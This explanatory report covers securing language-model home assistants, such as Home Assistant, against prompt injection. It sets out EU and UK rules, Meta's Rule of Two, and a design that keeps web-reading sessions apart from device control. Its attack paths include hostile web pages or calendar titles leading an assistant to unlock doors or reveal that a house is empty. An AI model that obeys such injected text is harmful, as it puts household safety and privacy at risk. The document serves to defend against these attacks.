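The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers connectable hardware and software supplied commercially. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. The main duties, which include secure design and fixing vulnerabilities, begin on 11 December 2027.

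The Act places no duties on people who build an assistant for their own home, because they don't supply it to anyone else. It also doesn't cover people who publish open-source code without a commercial purpose, or volunteers who contribute code to someone else's project. A hobbyist who starts selling robot kits would probably count as a manufacturer.

The Act places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", organisations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. They must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities. The Open Home Foundation, the non-profit that owns Home Assistant, may fit this description. Nabu Casa, which makes the official Home Assistant hardware, looks more like a manufacturer.

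Since 29 April 2024, UK law has placed duties on companies that make, import or sell connected consumer products. Manufacturers must avoid easily guessed default passwords, publish a contact for reporting security flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. These duties overlap with ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for consumer devices that also covers, for example, checking input data and coping with power cuts.

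These laws can make the parts that a hobbyist buys safer, but they do little to make the finished system safe. A lock could meet all three UK requirements and still open because a language model misunderstood a request.

### Where the advice runs out

The table compares three sources of advice on seven needs. The first column covers Home Assistant's security checklist and its instructions for voice control and AI.

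| Need | Home Assistant | Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre | Meta's Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which devices to expose | The minimum, with particular care over locks and garage doors | The fewest tools and permissions, read-only where possible | Supports least privilege as a separate principle |
| Combining web search with device control | Explains how, without an injection warning | Treat web pages as untrusted and keep instructions separate from them | The main subject |
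| Handling memory | Explains how to add it | Check entries, separate users and set expiry dates | Not covered |
| Limiting physical effects | Expose a door sensor instead of the lock | Approval for irreversible changes | Approval, but no physical limits |
| Protecting guests and children | No specific advice | No specific advice | Not covered |
| Logging | Tools for tracing actions and faults | Record prompts, tool calls, approvals and data sources | Not covered |
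| Recovery | Backups | Contain the problem, replace tokens and review access | Not covered |

The clearest gap in the guidance is how to protect guests and children. In November 2026, Home Assistant's developers asked for complaints from everyone in a home, including people who had not set up the system, according to Releasebot. This may lead to useful changes, but it isn't safety advice. The December release, described in *2026.12* (Nijhof, 2026), added an optional preview of a more careful wake-word check, in which a larger model on the owner's hardware checks the audio again before the assistant responds. This should prevent televisions from setting off the assistant in some cases, but it doesn't check whether a child or guest has permission to operate a device.

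There is also little advice on physical effects. Home Assistant lets a model call scripts as tools, and owners can use these scripts to limit what the model does. For example, an owner could leave the thermostat unexposed to the model and offer a script called "Warm the bedroom", which accepts 16 to 21 degrees and turns the heating down after an hour. If a false memory led the model to request 24 degrees, the script would reject the request. The owner has to write the limit into the script's steps, because the model might not follow a limit that appears only in the description.

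Home Assistant's logs show clearly what happened to a device. Nijhof lists a November addition that lets an owner follow an automation's record into the script it called. But tracing an injection also requires the text the model read. Home Assistant's *Google Gemini* describes detailed conversation logs as a troubleshooting option that the owner must turn on. Leaving these logs on would help after an attack, but would also store what guests said near the microphone. Deleting them after a week or two would be a reasonable compromise.

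A household can turn the Isle of Man centre's advice into a short recovery routine. The owner disconnects the model, revokes its token, and then checks the doors, heating and appliances by hand. The owner next checks places where a false instruction can persist, such as memory, scheduled actions and automations. Restoring an older backup may remove a hostile automation, but it will not clean a memory that the AI company stores.

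### The Rule of Two in a home

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the most useful of these documents for deciding which abilities to combine. Meta calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" (large language models), and therefore tries to limit the damage from a successful attack. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

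- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires the agent to be supervised, such as by a person's approval or another reliable check. An assistant that searches the web, knows who is at home and can unlock the front door has all three. A hostile web page could make it unlock the door when nobody is home, or reveal to an attacker that the house is empty.

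An assistant that can unlock a door has both B and C, because a lock is a sensitive system and unlocking it changes something. If the assistant also reads any untrusted text, it has all three, even without information about who is at home.

| Setup | A | B | C | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, occupancy and the lock | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs supervision |
| Web search and lamps | Yes | Arguably no | Yes | Allowed, if the lamps reveal nothing private |
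| Occupancy and the lock, with typed requests from the owner only | No | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Web search and occupancy, with no devices to operate | Yes | Yes | Through search queries | Needs supervision, unless the queries cannot carry private data |

The table shows how much the rule leaves to the builder's judgement. Even reading the state of the lamps may let a model infer whether anyone is home. A web search sends words to an outside server, so a model that has inferred the house is empty could include that in a query.

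An assistant that takes only spoken commands can still receive untrusted input, because its microphone picks up more than the owner's voice. Accepting only typed requests from the owner's signed-in phone comes much closer to keeping untrusted input out.

Meta allows an agent to move between combinations during a session if the change breaks the attacker's path. In its example, an agent browses the internet, then permanently loses the ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. A home assistant could similarly read a web page and then tell the owner who is home, if it can no longer search or operate anything. This switch cannot make it safe for the assistant to unlock the door, because the switch removes its ability to operate the lock.

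Meta describes a new session as one with a fresh context. If the assistant loads saved memories into that session, the builder should treat the session as having property A, unless ordinary software has kept out anything that came from untrusted content.

Meta presents the rule as an addition to other security measures. The rule does not prevent a model's own mistakes, and a person may approve a harmful action without reading it.

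### Separating reading from acting

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, find that recent work on agents is moving toward separating the part that reasons from the part that acts. They argue that developers should build these boundaries into the system's structure instead of relying on written instructions to the model. At home, the most useful boundary is between the session that reads the web and the session that operates devices.

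Home Assistant already documents a similar setup, though not for security. Its Gemini integration cannot use Google Search alongside other tools because Google's API doesn't allow it. As a workaround, Home Assistant suggests creating a second agent that can only search. The agent that controls devices calls the search agent through a script and gets its answer back. Home Assistant also suggests using separate agents for conversation and device control with small local models, which may struggle to do both.

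The search workaround stops a hostile page from reaching the devices directly, but the page can still influence the search agent's answer. The script returns that answer as ordinary text, so the page can use it to pass a sentence to the model that controls the home. The same weakness let an appointment title pass from Gemini's calendar agent to its orchestrator.

A fixed-format answer removes most of that path. Suppose an owner says, "If it's going to rain this afternoon, close the skylight." Ordinary software sends a search-only session a prepared question about rain in the owner's town. The session has no information about the household and no device tools, and it must answer in this form:

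```
{
  "rain_expected": "yes",
  "start_hour": 15
}
```

Ordinary code then checks the answer. It accepts only "yes" with a whole-number hour from 0 to 23, or "no" or "unknown" without an hour, so there are 26 possible answers. The code passes the accepted answer to the device session, which has the owner's original request but has never received the web page or any sentence based on it.

A hostile page can still make the search session return a false answer, but only one of the 26 that the owner has planned for. The answer cannot mention the front door or add another request. In this case, the code could even close the skylight itself without a second model.

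Home Assistant's OpenAI connection offers a starting point. It supports "AI tasks", which let automations and scripts request data from a model, and these tasks can combine web search with structured output. The owner still needs code to check the values, because a field that permits any text would let an instruction through. Adding a free-text "summary" field for convenience would undo much of the protection.

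The remaining risk depends on what the household does with a false answer. These examples are illustrations.

| Request | Permitted answer | Worst result of a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Close the skylight if rain is coming | Yes, no or unknown, with an hour | Rain comes in, or the skylight closes on a dry day |
| Warm the hall before a frost | A whole number from −30 to 40 | The heating runs unnecessarily, up to the script's limit |
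| Unlock the door if a delivery is due | Yes or no | A stranger can walk in |

In the last example, a single false "yes" is enough to unlock the door. The format is as strict as it can be, but no format can prevent this, because the owner has let an outside source decide when the door unlocks.

Many questions, such as who won last night's match, need an answer in sentences. Ordinary software can send the search session's answer straight to the speaker or screen, but it must keep the answer out of the device session's history, where any hostile text in it could affect a later request. Speaking the answer aloud adds a small risk that a microphone will pick it up and the system will treat it as a command. Amazon Echo speakers have obeyed commands in audio they played themselves.

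### A design for one house

An owner can apply the same separation to everything the assistant does, with four arrangements in place of one powerful assistant.

| Purpose | What the model can read | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | The web, but nothing about the home | Speak, or return a fixed-format answer |
| Everyday control | The user's request and the exposed devices | Operate lamps and blinds, and run scripts with built-in limits |
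| Finding faults | Logs and device states, with web search turned off | Suggest repairs that the owner carries out |
| Unlocking doors | No model | Nothing, because people use a key, a keypad or the lock's own app |

The everyday session should not include mail, messages, web pages or memories drawn from them. It will still pick up speech from guests and the television, so it should control only devices that anyone in the room could safely operate, which may rule out blinds over an accessible window. Wall switches should keep working so that a visitor can turn on a light or lower the heating without learning how to talk to the assistant.

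The fault-finding session reads a lot of private information, and the logs it reads may contain text written by outsiders, such as the title of a calendar event. Read-only access stops it from changing the home, but an AI app may have other tools that can send information out. The owner should turn these off for that conversation.

For a hobby robot, the everyday row should also include the speed limits and independent stop that protect people when the model is wrong. An owner who wants the robot to answer questions from the web can give that job to the search session, which has no access to the motors.

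This design combines published advice with documented features, and no one appears to have tested it as a whole. An owner can easily check its main protection by asking each session to operate something outside its list and confirming that it has no way to do so.

### Is this too much trouble for a hobbyist?

The lack of publicly reported attacks on households supports the view that hobbyists are unlikely targets. In *The Future of Voice Security*, a discussion on Home Assistant's forum, one user worried that someone might tamper with an assistant's written instructions. Another replied that prompt injection can be an issue but is not an immediate worry, because anything that compromised the instructions would also compromise other parts of the system. That is a good answer for an intruder who can edit the owner's settings, but it does not cover a stranger who sends a prompt injection in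 an invitation, because the stranger needs no access to the system.

The low risk does justify starting with the easiest precautions. If unlocking the door by phone takes ten seconds longer than asking for it, an owner who does this twice a day loses about two hours a year (20 × 365 = 7,300 seconds). Most owners would probably accept that delay to keep a lock away from a model that can also make ordinary mistakes. Someone who has connected only a few lamps has little reason to build separate sessions, but a person with a hostile former partner or a connected front door has much more reason to do so.

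Running the model at home addresses a separate problem, privacy, because it can keep the household's requests on the owner's computer. Some outside services reuse those requests. Google, for example, uses prompts and responses from the free plan of its Gemini API to improve its products, according to Home Assistant. Home Assistant's founder, Schoutsen, adds in *AI is optional, privacy isn't* that local control keeps devices working whatever happens to their manufacturer.

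Running a model locally does not prevent prompt injection, because the attack works through the text the model reads, such as a hostile web page. A local model may be easier to mislead than a commercial one. In Khodayari and colleagues' tests, small models followed injections on live web pages more often than commercial models did, and Home Assistant's Ollama connection uses a small model, Qwen3 4B, by default.

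A local model is much safer if it also has no web search, messages or outside tools, because this removes untrusted text from its input. A commercial model with the same restrictions would gain the same protection. For simple commands, the owner can do without a language model, since Home Assistant's fixed-command program already handles them.

The most serious objection to strict limits is that they remove the reason for having an agent. *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup* (Bhutani, 2026) describes a system full of abandoned entries, duplicate connections and broken automations, and reports that Claude helped to audit, debug and improve it. A model confined to a few lamps could not have done this. For such a job, an owner could start with read-only access, make a backup, and then allow changes during one supervised session with no web search. Permanent access would be more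 convenient, but this kind of work is only occasional.

If the assistant can't control the lock, someone who can't easily use a key or phone may have to wait for help. The December release of Home Assistant added triggers for holding down a physical button, so an ordinary automation could unlock the door from a button beside a bed or on a wheelchair. Anyone who picked up the button could also unlock the door, but text on a web page could not trigger the button.
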